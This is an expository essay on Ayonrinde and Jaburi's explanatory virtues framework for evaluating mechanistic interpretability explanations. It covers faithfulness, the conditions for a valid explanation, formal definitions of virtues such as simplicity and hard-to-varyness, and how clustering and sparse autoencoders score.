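# The explanatory virtues framework for judging mechanistic interpretability explanations

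## What a mechanistic explanation of a neural network must be

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody writes down how the finished network solves its task. When the network runs, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers try to work out what the activations stand for and what the layers do with them, so that people can predict the network's behaviour and correct it when it goes wrong.

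The explanatory virtues framework is a set of criteria for judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed it in *Evaluating Explanations* (May 2025), the second paper in a series on the philosophy of the field. In the first paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they ask what counts as a mechanistic explanation. That paper appeared in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

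The series is called "The Strange Science", and the field is strange because researchers run experiments on a mathematical object whose formula they already have. They can read every weight of a network, repeat any experiment exactly and overwrite any activation, which is far more access than a biologist has to a cell. They still need experiments because this low-level knowledge is not enough to understand how the network does what it does.

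Researchers also need a way to tell when an experiment has misled them. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain whose signal tracked the emotions in the pictures, because it tested so many spots that some correlated by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and had learned nothing. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple classifier on its activations. The classifier could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones to some extent, because even with random weights the activations carry traces of the input words. A careless reader would wrongly conclude that the network computes sentiment.

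*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers often validate their methods by checking whether the results look plausible. It describes evaluation as one of the field's most pressing open problems.

Careful research can still produce competing explanations of the same neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi open with two teams that studied the same algebraic task and arrived at incompatible mechanisms for the same model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments on networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. It reports that many different circuits (subsets of a network's components that supposedly carry out a task) reproduced the same behaviour, and that several algorithms fitted the same network. A researcher with no criteria for choosing among such explanations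 can suspend judgement or go by taste.

### The explanation inside the network

Criteria of this kind assume that there is something for an explanation to get right. On what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the classical view of machine learning, there is little. This view treats a network as a black box that extrapolates from its training data. Its predictions are like an oracle's, in that people can trust them because earlier ones were right, but not because of any reasons given for them. Someone who gets a share tip from an AI would want reasons based on the company's business. A good track record is a poor substitute, especially if the AI might have aims of its own.

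They contrast this with the "explanatory view", which starts from generalisation, the ability of a network to do well on inputs it never met in training. A network can only do this by exploiting regularities, which are patterns that allow a shorter description. For instance, a long table of a pendulum's positions can be replaced by one equation and a starting point. Training data inherits such regularities from the world, and a network that predicts unseen data must have captured some of them in its internal structure. That structure produces the output, so it already amounts to an implicit explanation of the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the ur-explanation, the idealised explanation of a model's behaviour on some range of inputs in terms of the internal structures the model has learned.

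An ur-explanation consists of computations over representations. The framework uses three tests for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a pattern of activations is claimed to represent the fact that a text is in French. First, it must be possible to tell from the pattern whether the text is French. Second, the network must use this information, so that deleting it makes the network worse at its task. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so transplanting it into a run on an English text should make the network more likely to treat that text as French. The random BERT passes the first test because its activations contain traces of sentiment, but it fails the second because it has no competence at any task that a deletion could reduce.

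The companion paper argues that successful networks contain this kind of order by adapting Hilary Putnam's argument for taking scientific theories at face value. Putnam argued that the success of these theories in predicting new phenomena would be a miracle if they were nowhere near the truth. Networks also predict new data extremely well, and the paper argues that this would be just as miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of that data. The argument gives decent reason to think that a good network has captured something, but weaker reason to think that what it has captured is orderly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. They also hold that each network has only one ur-explanation, which is a further claim.

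### Two kinds of faithfulness

If the target is an ur-explanation, we can separate two things that researchers mean when they call an explanation faithful. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network.

Suppose a network takes two numbers, a and b, and returns a² − b². It could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply a + b by a − b. With 5 and 3 as inputs, the first method computes 25 − 9 and the second computes 8 × 2, and both give 16. The two methods agree for every pair of numbers, so comparing inputs with outputs cannot reveal which one the network uses.

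Now suppose someone looks at the middle layer and finds 8 and 2. The explanation "it squares and subtracts" is still perfectly faithful to the network's behaviour, but it is wrong about the mechanism. This error matters when someone intervenes. If they overwrite the 2 with a 3, the network returns 8 × 3 = 24. Nobody could predict this from the squaring explanation, because it doesn't include the number that changed.

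Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the stronger notion layer by layer. Take a model M, an explanation E and a distribution D of inputs. For each layer i, E gives certain intermediate activations sᵢ, and M produces its own activations xᵢ. The more closely the two match on inputs from D, the more faithful E is in the explanatory sense. Explanatory faithfulness therefore comes in degrees, and an explanation can be faithful for one kind of input but not for another. The definition does not specify how to measure closeness.

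It also ties the steps of an explanation to the layers of the network, which is a problem because a network might spread the multiplication in the example over three layers. The sum-and-difference explanation would then describe the method correctly but not cover the layers in between. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a follow-up co-written by Ayonrinde, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that engineers can often flatten a computation into fewer layers or stretch it over more, so layer boundaries need not coincide with meaningful units of computation. They propose "compositional faithfulness" instead. The researcher divides the network into parts, which need not be layers, and the explanation of each part must contain enough detail to reconstruct what that part does, to within a chosen tolerance. If the reconstruction is exact, the behaviour of the whole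 follows from the parts, but if it is only approximate, small errors in many parts could presumably add up.

### Four conditions for validity

A mechanistic explanation should be faithful to the model, but it must also be the right type of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid mechanistic explanation as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network, not the software around it. A language model, strictly speaking, takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A chatbot is a larger system that includes other software to pick a token and feed it back in, and perhaps a search tool or a second model. An explanation of a chatbot's answer based on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, therefore fails this condition because it explains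 the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the restriction is an accident of how the field developed. It also has a drawback, because people deal with systems, and a system of many interacting models may be hard to understand by studying one model, just as a flock is hard to understand by studying one bird.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, the causal chain is complete, but the explanation is not ontic because there is no aether. In machine learning, a 2023 account by Vikrant Varma and colleagues of "grokking", the sudden shift of some networks from memorising to generalising, relies on a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this account as an example of an explanation that is not ontic, because they do not count efficiency as a real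 entity in the model.

The ontic condition is the hardest of the four to apply. The variables that matter in a network are usually not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that there may be no clear test for whether such a variable is real. They rely instead on the no-miracles argument that if an explanation keeps predicting the activations correctly, at each layer and under intervention, the entities it posits probably exist. So in practice, the evidence that an explanation is ontic is much the same as the evidence that it is faithful.

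The causal-mechanistic condition requires an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. Several familiar kinds of explanation lack one:

- A cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms. The atoms are real, but no steps lead from them to the weight.
- Ice cream sales are higher on days with shark attacks, so news of an attack lets one predict, with 85% confidence in the authors' invented case, that sales will be above average. This is a correlation, and hot weather or crowded beaches may well produce both.
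- A metal rod expands when heated because all metals do. That cites a law. A mechanism would be that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod.
- The heart exists to pump blood. That gives a purpose and leaves out the chambers, valves and muscles.

A mechanistic explanation can cite general laws, but they cannot replace the steps of the mechanism. Appeal to general laws is one of the virtues discussed later.

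The philosopher Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, which are not causal, so explanations of them need a non-causal interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call networks mathematical objects, which makes this argument hard to dismiss. Causal language is still useful because a researcher can overwrite an activation in a running network and watch the output change. Barez and colleagues include such interventions in their definition of the field. A mathematician could redescribe the experiment as evaluating a slightly different function, but the explanation would still have to specify each step and what happens when someone alters it.

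Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" makes no such predictions, since even a year without seasons would be consistent with it. In the arithmetic example, "it squares and subtracts" is falsifiable because it implies that 25 and 9 appear in the middle layer, and it is false because they don't. "The middle layer helps with the arithmetic" is much harder to falsify because it is compatible with almost anything one might find there.

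### Choosing among valid explanations

The four conditions are broad. For any network and any input, a record of every operation the network performs on that input meets all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation. It concerns the model, mentions only real components, leaves no gaps and makes exact predictions. It is even a formal proof that the network returns its output for that input. But it is useless to a person who wants to understand the network, because it is no shorter than the computation.

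An explanation must meet all of these conditions to be a valid mechanistic explanation. One that doesn't may still be useful for other purposes, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they intend no insult by excluding it. Valid explanations still need to be ranked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask, "Given two competing explanatory theories, which should we prefer?" Philosophers of science call this the problem of theory choice.

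Ayonrinde and Jaburi's answer depends on a distinction between explanatory virtues and explanatory values. A virtue is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, while a value is any property that researchers prize, for good reasons or bad. If a field favoured explanations that fit neatly into a diagram, neatness would be one of its values, but it would be a virtue only if neat explanations were true more often than messy ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to prize the properties that indicate truth.

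Much depends on the claim that the virtues indicate truth, but the paper does little to establish it. The authors refer readers to a 2018 book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a defence, and otherwise hope that readers will agree. Following Karl Popper, the authors hold that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it, so a virtue is only a reason to prefer one explanation to another when all else is equal.

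In the companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the interpreter, partly because interpreters bring their own concepts. Even a method that seems purely data-driven carries assumptions. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Anyone who uses one assumes that the network's concepts combine by addition and that only a few are active at once. A network may also contain what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no human could grasp however good the explanation. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that humans can understand everything important in such a network, or, in its weaker form, most of it. They offer no argument for the principle, but they grant that the field is in serious trouble if even the weak form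 is false.

The best explanation also depends on its purpose. Someone who has to guarantee the safety of a critical system needs far more precision than someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour in roughly the right direction. The companion paper quotes the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The paper adds that choosing how to measure precision is itself a judgement about what matters.

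*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to reconcile this with virtues that are supposed to track truth. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but that once a researcher has fixed which questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take and how to score its errors, which explanation does best is objective. A user who only needs outputs can be content with "it squares and subtracts", but that won't do for an engineer who plans to edit the middle layer, because that layer holds 8 and 2.

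## The virtues and how each is defined

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science: Bayesian reasoning, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories, David Deutsch's account of good explanations, and the view that explaining something means deriving it from a law. They call a virtue empirical if assessing it requires data, and theoretical if the explanation alone is enough to assess it. They define most of the virtues with formulas, so that researchers have a common way to compare the same explanations.

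### Virtues from probability

Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner should believe an explanation in proportion to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) take the logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum, and split the sum into parts that correspond to qualities people value in explanations. An explanation here is anything that assigns probabilities to possible observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt most of these parts. Below, E is the explanation, B is the background theory, x is the data available when someone devised E, and xᵢ is a single observation in x.

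- Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability that E gives to all the data together.
- Descriptiveness is Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E), which measures how well E predicts each observation by itself.
- Co-explanation is log P(x | E) − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E), which measures what E gains by predicting how the observations go together.
- Precision is the average of log P(x | E) over possible data, and is higher when E makes narrower predictions.
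- Power is the average of descriptiveness over possible data.
- Unification is the average of co-explanation over possible data, or precision minus power.
- The prior is P(E | B), the probability of E given the background theory alone.

Suppose someone tosses two coins and both land heads. One explanation is that the coins are fair and independent, which gives each of the four possible pairs a probability of 1/4. Another is that a hidden link makes both coins land the same way up, with heads and tails equally likely. This gives two heads a probability of 1/2, two tails 1/2 and a mixed pair 0. The scores listed below accuracy use base-2 logarithms, so they are in bits.

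| | Independent fair coins | Always equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Log accuracy | −2 | −1 |
| Descriptiveness | −2 | −2 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | −2 | −1 |
| Power | −2 | −2 |
| Unification | 0 | 1 |

The hidden link doesn't help predict either coin by itself, since both explanations give each coin an even chance of heads. Its only advantage is the one bit of co-explanation.

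The last three rows average over the explanation's own predictions, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's text agrees, defining precision as the expected log-likelihood if the explanation is true, and it is a better guide than their formula. The formula averages over data drawn from 𝒳, which they introduce as the set of possible observations, but a set alone doesn't determine how likely each observation is. Treating all four pairs as equally likely would lower the precision of "always equal" from −1 to minus infinity, because that explanation gives mixed pairs zero probability. Using real-world frequencies would make precision a measure of expected fit to the facts, so it would no longer be a theoretical virtue.

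The definitions also overlap. Log accuracy is the sum of descriptiveness and co-explanation, so treating all three as separate merits counts the fit to the data twice. Precision, power and unification overlap in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their virtues are not fully independent, but still list all six separately when they grade methods.

It's also doubtful that precision meets their requirement that a virtue make an explanation more likely to be true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that power can be a virtue or a vice. Definite predictions are easier to refute and to learn from, but the world may be less predictable than the explanation implies. Before any data arrive, a claim that rules out more possibilities is, if anything, less likely to be true. Once there are data, a precise explanation gains more support if its predictions are accurate. For example, each matching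 pair of flips doubles the odds that the coins are "always equal" rather than independent, and one mixed pair refutes "always equal".

### Kuhn's criteria

Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt all five but change some of the meanings. For Kuhn, a consistent theory agrees with itself and with other accepted theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation E as inconsistent if it entails a contradiction (E ⊨ ⊥), which covers only internal consistency. Agreement with other theories could still be reflected in the prior.

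The framework equates scope with unification. However, Kuhn describes scope as a theory having consequences far beyond the observations it was designed to explain, which sounds more like the framework's definition of fruitfulness. Kuhn's simplicity, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise be isolated, is close to the framework's unification.

The framework defines fruitfulness as P(x′ | E), where x′ is data that was not available when someone devised the explanation. This is the accuracy formula applied to new data. The framework compares accuracy to a machine-learning model's performance on its training set, and fruitfulness to its performance on its test set. Its example of fruitfulness is general relativity, which predicted how far the sun would bend starlight before Arthur Eddington measured it in 1919. The framework also counts practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness,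 such as when an explanation helps engineers make a model forget something, although the formula has no term for this.

For simplicity they give three measures, and lower is better on each:

- Parsimony is the number of entities that the explanation posits.
- Conciseness is the description length |E|_B, the number of bits needed to state E given the background theory B.
- Kolmogorov complexity, k(E), is the length of the shortest computer program that produces E.

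Different measures of simplicity can favour different theories. Kuhn points out that Copernicus needed one circle per planet to account for the rough features of planetary motion, such as the way planets sometimes appear to move backwards, while Ptolemy needed two. But astronomers' actual work was computing where a planet would be on a given night, which took about the same effort in both systems.

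A deeper problem with counting entities or hypotheses is that any theory can be rewritten as a single hypothesis. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) reviews how to do this by defining a new symbol, Ξ, that contains everything the theory asserts, and then writing the theory as Ξ = 0. A similar trick merges all of a theory's types of entity into one. Description length is harder to manipulate this way, provided that the definition of Ξ counts towards the total. But someone whose background theory, B, already contains Ξ can state the law in a few bits, so description length depends on B. Changing the programming language shifts Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

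### Hard-to-vary explanations

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability as a virtue but give no formula for it. Deutsch (2011), in *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues that falsifiability is not enough. In a Greek myth, Persephone must visit Hades once a year under a marriage contract enforced by a magic seed, and the grief of her mother Demeter brings winter. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it is false because Australia is warm when Greece is cold. Deutsch objects that its details have almost nothing to do with winter. He invents a version that fits the same observations, in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by filling the underworld with cool air, which drives hot air up to the surface and causes summer.

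The true explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, can't be altered so freely. The tilt also accounts for the height of the sun at different times of year, and it implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons. If the seasons had been the same everywhere, no small change to the explanation could have made it fit. Deutsch calls such an explanation hard to vary. He distinguishes this from simplicity, because "Demeter did it" is very simple but just as easy to vary as the full myth.

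Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn the idea into a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is accuracy and k is some measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of hv, where its neighbours are the explanations reachable by inserting, deleting, replacing or transposing a few symbols. In the coin example, suppose stating the hidden link takes 10 extra bits. Each matching pair adds one bit to the accuracy of the explanation with the link, relative to the one without it. The two explanations therefore tie after ten matching pairs, and the one with the link is better from the eleventh on.

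If someone replaces Demeter with another goddess, the myth's predictions stay the same and its complexity barely changes, so the two versions tie under the formula. An ordinary local maximum allows ties, so this edit doesn't count against the myth, although it is exactly the kind of edit Deutsch has in mind. A strict local maximum, which must beat all its neighbours, would exclude the myth. But it would also exclude the axis-tilt theory, because one can swap a word for a synonym of the same length. The definition therefore needs a way to tell a rewording from a rival claim, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't supply one. Their text also requires that a modification do worse on new data, but the formula includes only the old data.

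The framework also includes a test for ad hoc additions, based on the work of the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Suppose a defender adds a hypothesis H to an explanation E to account for awkward data x′. H is ad hoc if it makes the data more probable, P(x′ | E, H) > P(x′ | E), but is itself less probable given E and B, P(H | E, B) < P(H). The degree of ad hocness is the size of that drop, P(H) − P(H | E, B).

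Deutsch describes how a Greek who learned about Australian summers could have patched the myth by adding that Demeter's sadness drives warmth into the southern hemisphere. The patch helps the myth fit the data, which meets one condition for being ad hoc. The other condition, as stated in words, is that neither E nor B gives evidence for H, and the patch meets this too. But the inequality is stronger, because it requires E and B to count against H. If the myth implies nothing about where warmth goes, the two probabilities are equal and the patch scores zero. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, treats ad hocness as a lack of coherence, and a patch can fail to cohere with a theory that implies nothing about it. Replacing "less than" with "no greater than" would make the inequality match the verbal condition.

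### General laws

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a general law. A law must hold in all cases and not by accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with the statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, which might be true but only by coincidence.

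In the explanatory virtues framework, an explanation is nomological if it appeals to general laws or universal principles about neural networks. It doesn't have to be a deduction from those laws. This virtue has no formula, and the definition leaves open how general a principle must be. A researcher who finds the same circuit in five trained networks may have found a law, or a regularity that holds only by accident.

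Ayonrinde and Jaburi mark only falsifiability and being causal-mechanistic as essential virtues. Both are also conditions of validity, so every valid explanation has them. They consider simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness the most important virtues for choosing among valid explanations.

### Grading the straightforward explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves grade the straightforward explanation, the full record of a network's operations on an input, so it makes a good test of the formulas. They credit it with accuracy, descriptiveness, precision, power, consistency and both essential virtues. It fails on simplicity, co-explanation, unification, fruitfulness, hard-to-varyness and nomologicity, and it makes no reference to priors.

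The formulas support the favourable grades. The record gives the network's actual output a probability of 1, so its score is the logarithm of 1, which is 0, the highest possible for descriptiveness, precision and power. The formulas also support the verdict on simplicity, since the record is enormous.

The formula and the verdict agree on co-explanation, but for different reasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi fail the record because it treats every input separately. The formula gives zero because the joint probability of the outputs and the product of their separate probabilities are both 1. Any explanation that predicts each output with certainty gets the same zero. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note this special case, in which the explanation leaves no room for the data to vary, so one observation adds no information about another. The network from earlier, for example, computes a² − b² by multiplying a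 + b by a − b. The explanation "it multiplies the sum by the difference" covers every input with one short rule, but it also scores zero for co-explanation and unification. This is a serious gap, because trained networks are mostly deterministic and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want these virtues to reward finding a single mechanism behind many cases.

They judge that the record fails on hard-to-varyness because a small change to one weight typically makes no difference to performance. Whether it also fails under the formula depends on what counts as data. If the data are exact numerical outputs, a change in the last decimal place reduces accuracy to zero. If the data are only the network's top answers, many of the weights can be rounded without changing any answer, which shortens the explanation and raises hv. In that case, they are right that the record is not at a local maximum.

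The formula for fruitfulness gives the straightforward explanation the highest possible score, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the explanation provides no novel predictions. They justify its high grades for accuracy and precision by calling it a complete representation of the model. A complete representation includes the weights and the instructions for using them, so anyone who has it can run the network on a new input and predict its output with certainty, which makes P(x′ | E) equal to 1. Their verdict would be right if the explanation were only the record for one input, which contains no information about other inputs. The verdict also makes better sense on Kuhn's meaning of fruitfulness, since he wanted a theory to reveal new phenomena or unnoticed relationships, and a reader given only the weights would still have to find these.

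The formulas also don't specify whether the data x include activations. The explanation "it squares and subtracts" has perfect accuracy for the same network if x contains only outputs, but zero accuracy if x includes the middle layer's activations. Accuracy therefore measures explanatory faithfulness only if the researcher includes the activations in x.

### How much each virtue counts

Kuhn thought his criteria couldn't settle a choice between theories, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. Accuracy alone didn't decide between the oxygen theory of combustion and its rival, the phlogiston theory. The oxygen theory accounted for weights in chemical reactions, while the phlogiston theory could account for why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. In astronomy, consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the time relied on a stationary Earth, but simplicity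 in one sense favoured Copernicus. Kuhn concluded that the criteria function "not as rules, which determine choice, but values, which influence it" (quoted in Norton, 2021, *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no weights either. They suggest looking for explanations on a Pareto frontier, where no rival does better on one virtue without doing worse on another. This eliminates some candidates but doesn't settle whether a simple, rough explanation is better than a complicated, accurate one. They add that researchers with different goals can weigh the virtues differently. That is sensible advice for picking a tool, but it is hard to reconcile with their definition of a virtue, because how strongly simplicity indicates truth shouldn't depend on the researcher's goals.

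*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a more pessimistic version of the objection, from the philosopher Samir Okasha. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several voters' rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Okasha's argument treats each virtue as a voter, with the result that the virtues cannot determine a choice at all.

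The formulas provide a partial reply, because Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and measurements in a common unit carry more information than a ranking does. Log accuracy and description length are both measured in bits, so one can be subtracted from the other, as in hv. Bayes' rule also sets the weights, giving every term in Wojtowicz and DeDeo's sum a weight of one. They argue that other weightings lead to recognisable errors. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may give too much weight to connecting the facts and too little to simplicity. But they also accept that the right amount of simplicity varies between domains, so someone still has to choose the prior. Nomologicity also has no numerical measure, so it can't be included in the sum.

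### Whether the virtues indicate truth

Even if the weight given to each virtue were settled, simplicity and unification might still make explanations convenient without making them likely to be true. This is the position of constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced. On his view, a theory should agree with everything observable, and its other virtues are practical reasons for using it.

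Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, apply this view to machine learning. They build a simple rule-based substitute for a neural network, require it to match the network on every observation so far, and repair it whenever a new observation reveals a mismatch. They use compactness and comprehensibility to help choose among substitutes that match, but do not claim that the substitute reveals the network's true reasoning.

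The dispute is narrower in mechanistic interpretability than in physics, because researchers can observe much more of what they are explaining. Müller and colleagues allow further measurements from inside the black box to count as observations. A constructive empiricist could therefore use evidence from the middle layer to reject "it squares and subtracts", without appealing to simplicity. The dispute matters when two explanations fit the outputs, the activations and the results of interventions equally well.

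Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on Schindler's 2018 book, *Theoretical Virtues in Science*, for the claim that the virtues indicate truth. Frost-Arnold's (2018) review of the book sets out its central argument, which borrows a result about witnesses from the philosopher John Earman. Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and each scientist is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. If their judgements are independent, ten endorsements raise the odds to about even, and twenty raise the probability above 99.9%. Schindler argues that scientists do judge roughly independently, because they weight the virtues differently. A theory with all the virtues will still persuade nearly all of them, and so is probably true.

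Frost-Arnold doubts that the judgements are independent, since scientists are more likely to accept a theory that 99% of their colleagues accept. He also says the argument requires simplicity, unifying power and fruitfulness to be more common among true theories than false ones, and he considers whether they are to be the central question. Schindler supports the argument with historical cases. In one, Dmitri Mendeleev kept his periodic law even though it implied an atomic weight of 240 for uranium, when the accepted value was 120. Schindler takes this to show that unifying power can rationally outweigh a poor fit to the facts. Frost-Arnold replies that Mendeleev thought the measurement was wrong, so he still believed that his theory fitted the facts. But Frost-Arnold also suggests that the argument could be repaired by reasoning that if unifying power can justify doubting a measurement, and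 only evidence can justify doubting evidence, then unifying power is evidence.

Even if the argument from many endorsements succeeds, it is about theories that have all the virtues and that nearly everyone accepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead need a reason to think that the simpler of two disputed explanations is more likely to be true. Schindler also considers the justification for focusing on novel predictions weak, so he gives them little help with fruitfulness, one of their three most important virtues.

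Norton's position is between the two camps. He thinks simplicity can be a guide to truth in a particular domain, but only as a stand-in for background facts about that domain. He thinks no general principle favours simple theories everywhere. On this view, the simplicity of an explanation of a neural network is evidence for it if training tends to produce simple mechanisms. Researchers could check whether it does on networks whose mechanisms they already know.

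## How clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits score, and what the authors ask of the field

Researchers usually get their explanations of a network from a method, such as training a sparse autoencoder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore grade methods as well as explanations, by how much each method rewards explanations with a given virtue. They cover clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, along with compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy.

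A rubric describes when a method gets a tick, a circle or a cross on each virtue. Four of its entries are roughly as follows.

| Virtue | Tick | Circle | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity | Scores explanations by description length or Kolmogorov complexity | Uses a weaker measure, such as a count of entities | Neglects simplicity |
| Fruitfulness | Rewards correct predictions even on test data chosen to be difficult | Rewards correct predictions on new data of the same kind | Checks only the data already in hand |
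| Hard-to-varyness | Checks that small changes make an explanation much worse | Makes some effort to avoid ad hoc explanations | Keeps producing explanations that are easy to alter without loss |
| Unification | Measures how well one account covers diverse observations | Could reward a unified account, but researchers don't normally use it that way | Gives a unified account no credit over a list of separate ones |

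The authors assigned the grades by judgement. They say others can reproduce them by applying the rubric, but the choice between a circle and a cross is often a matter of opinion. The grades rate methods rather than particular explanations. A method can reward simplicity and still return a long explanation, because the network may not have a short one.

For simplicity, the rubric gives description length a tick and a count of entities only a circle. Ayonrinde co-led the work that applied description length to sparse autoencoders. The table of grades puts ordinary sparse autoencoders and the description-length variant in one column, although the rubric would give them different marks for simplicity.

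### Clustering

To explain a network by clustering, a researcher sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses the network's output for a typical member of each group as the prediction for the whole group. In the earlier example of a network that computes a² − b², a cluster centred on the inputs 5 and 3 would get the prediction 16. More clusters give better predictions but a longer explanation, so the researcher can control simplicity directly by choosing the number of clusters.

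Clustering gets credit for falsifiability because its predictions are easy to check. If the cluster includes the pair 6 and 3, for which the network returns 27, the prediction is wrong. But clustering is not causal-mechanistic, since knowing that an input resembles 5 and 3 doesn't explain how the network gets from 5 and 3 to 16. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that it may not be fruitful if outliers distort the groups. Because a valid mechanistic explanation has to be causal-mechanistic, clustering is a baseline for the other methods.

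### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature values z, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. A standard version trains both parts to minimise

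‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms. A person or a language model then labels each feature, typically by looking at the texts that activate it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit SAEs with being falsifiable and predicting data outside the training set. They also see some co-explanation, because one dictionary of features has to account for all the activations in a layer. An SAE covers only what a layer represents, so it can be part of a causal explanation but not a complete one.

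Researchers usually measure an SAE's simplicity by its sparsity, the number of features active at once. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argue in *Interpretability as Compression* that this measure can mislead, because a larger dictionary can hold more specialised features, so fewer are needed for each input. At the extreme, the dictionary has one entry for every list of activations in the dataset, so exactly one feature is active at a time and the "explanation" is a lookup table.

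They propose to minimise description length instead, and call the result an MDL-SAE. Imagine sending the activations to a friend who already has the decoder. For each active feature, one has to send its value, which takes B bits, and its position in a dictionary of D features, which takes log₂ D bits. With L₀ active features, the total is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Suppose each value takes 8 bits. An SAE with 20 active features out of 16,384 needs 14 bits to identify each active feature, for a total of 20 × (14 + 8) = 440 bits. An SAE with 18 active features out of 131,072 needs 17 bits to identify each one, for a total of 18 × (17 + 8) = 450 bits. The second SAE is sparser, but its description is 10 bits longer.

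The same calculation for a real SAE, trained on the language model GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the lookup table, but it multiplies 7 by log₂ D where the formula adds them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE's code is still the shortest, but the comparison is biased in its favor because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes lose nothing.

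The formula does not count the bits needed to send the decoder, on the grounds that it is sent only once. This makes sense for transmitting data but less sense for an explanation, because a person has to learn what the features mean, and a larger dictionary takes more work to learn.

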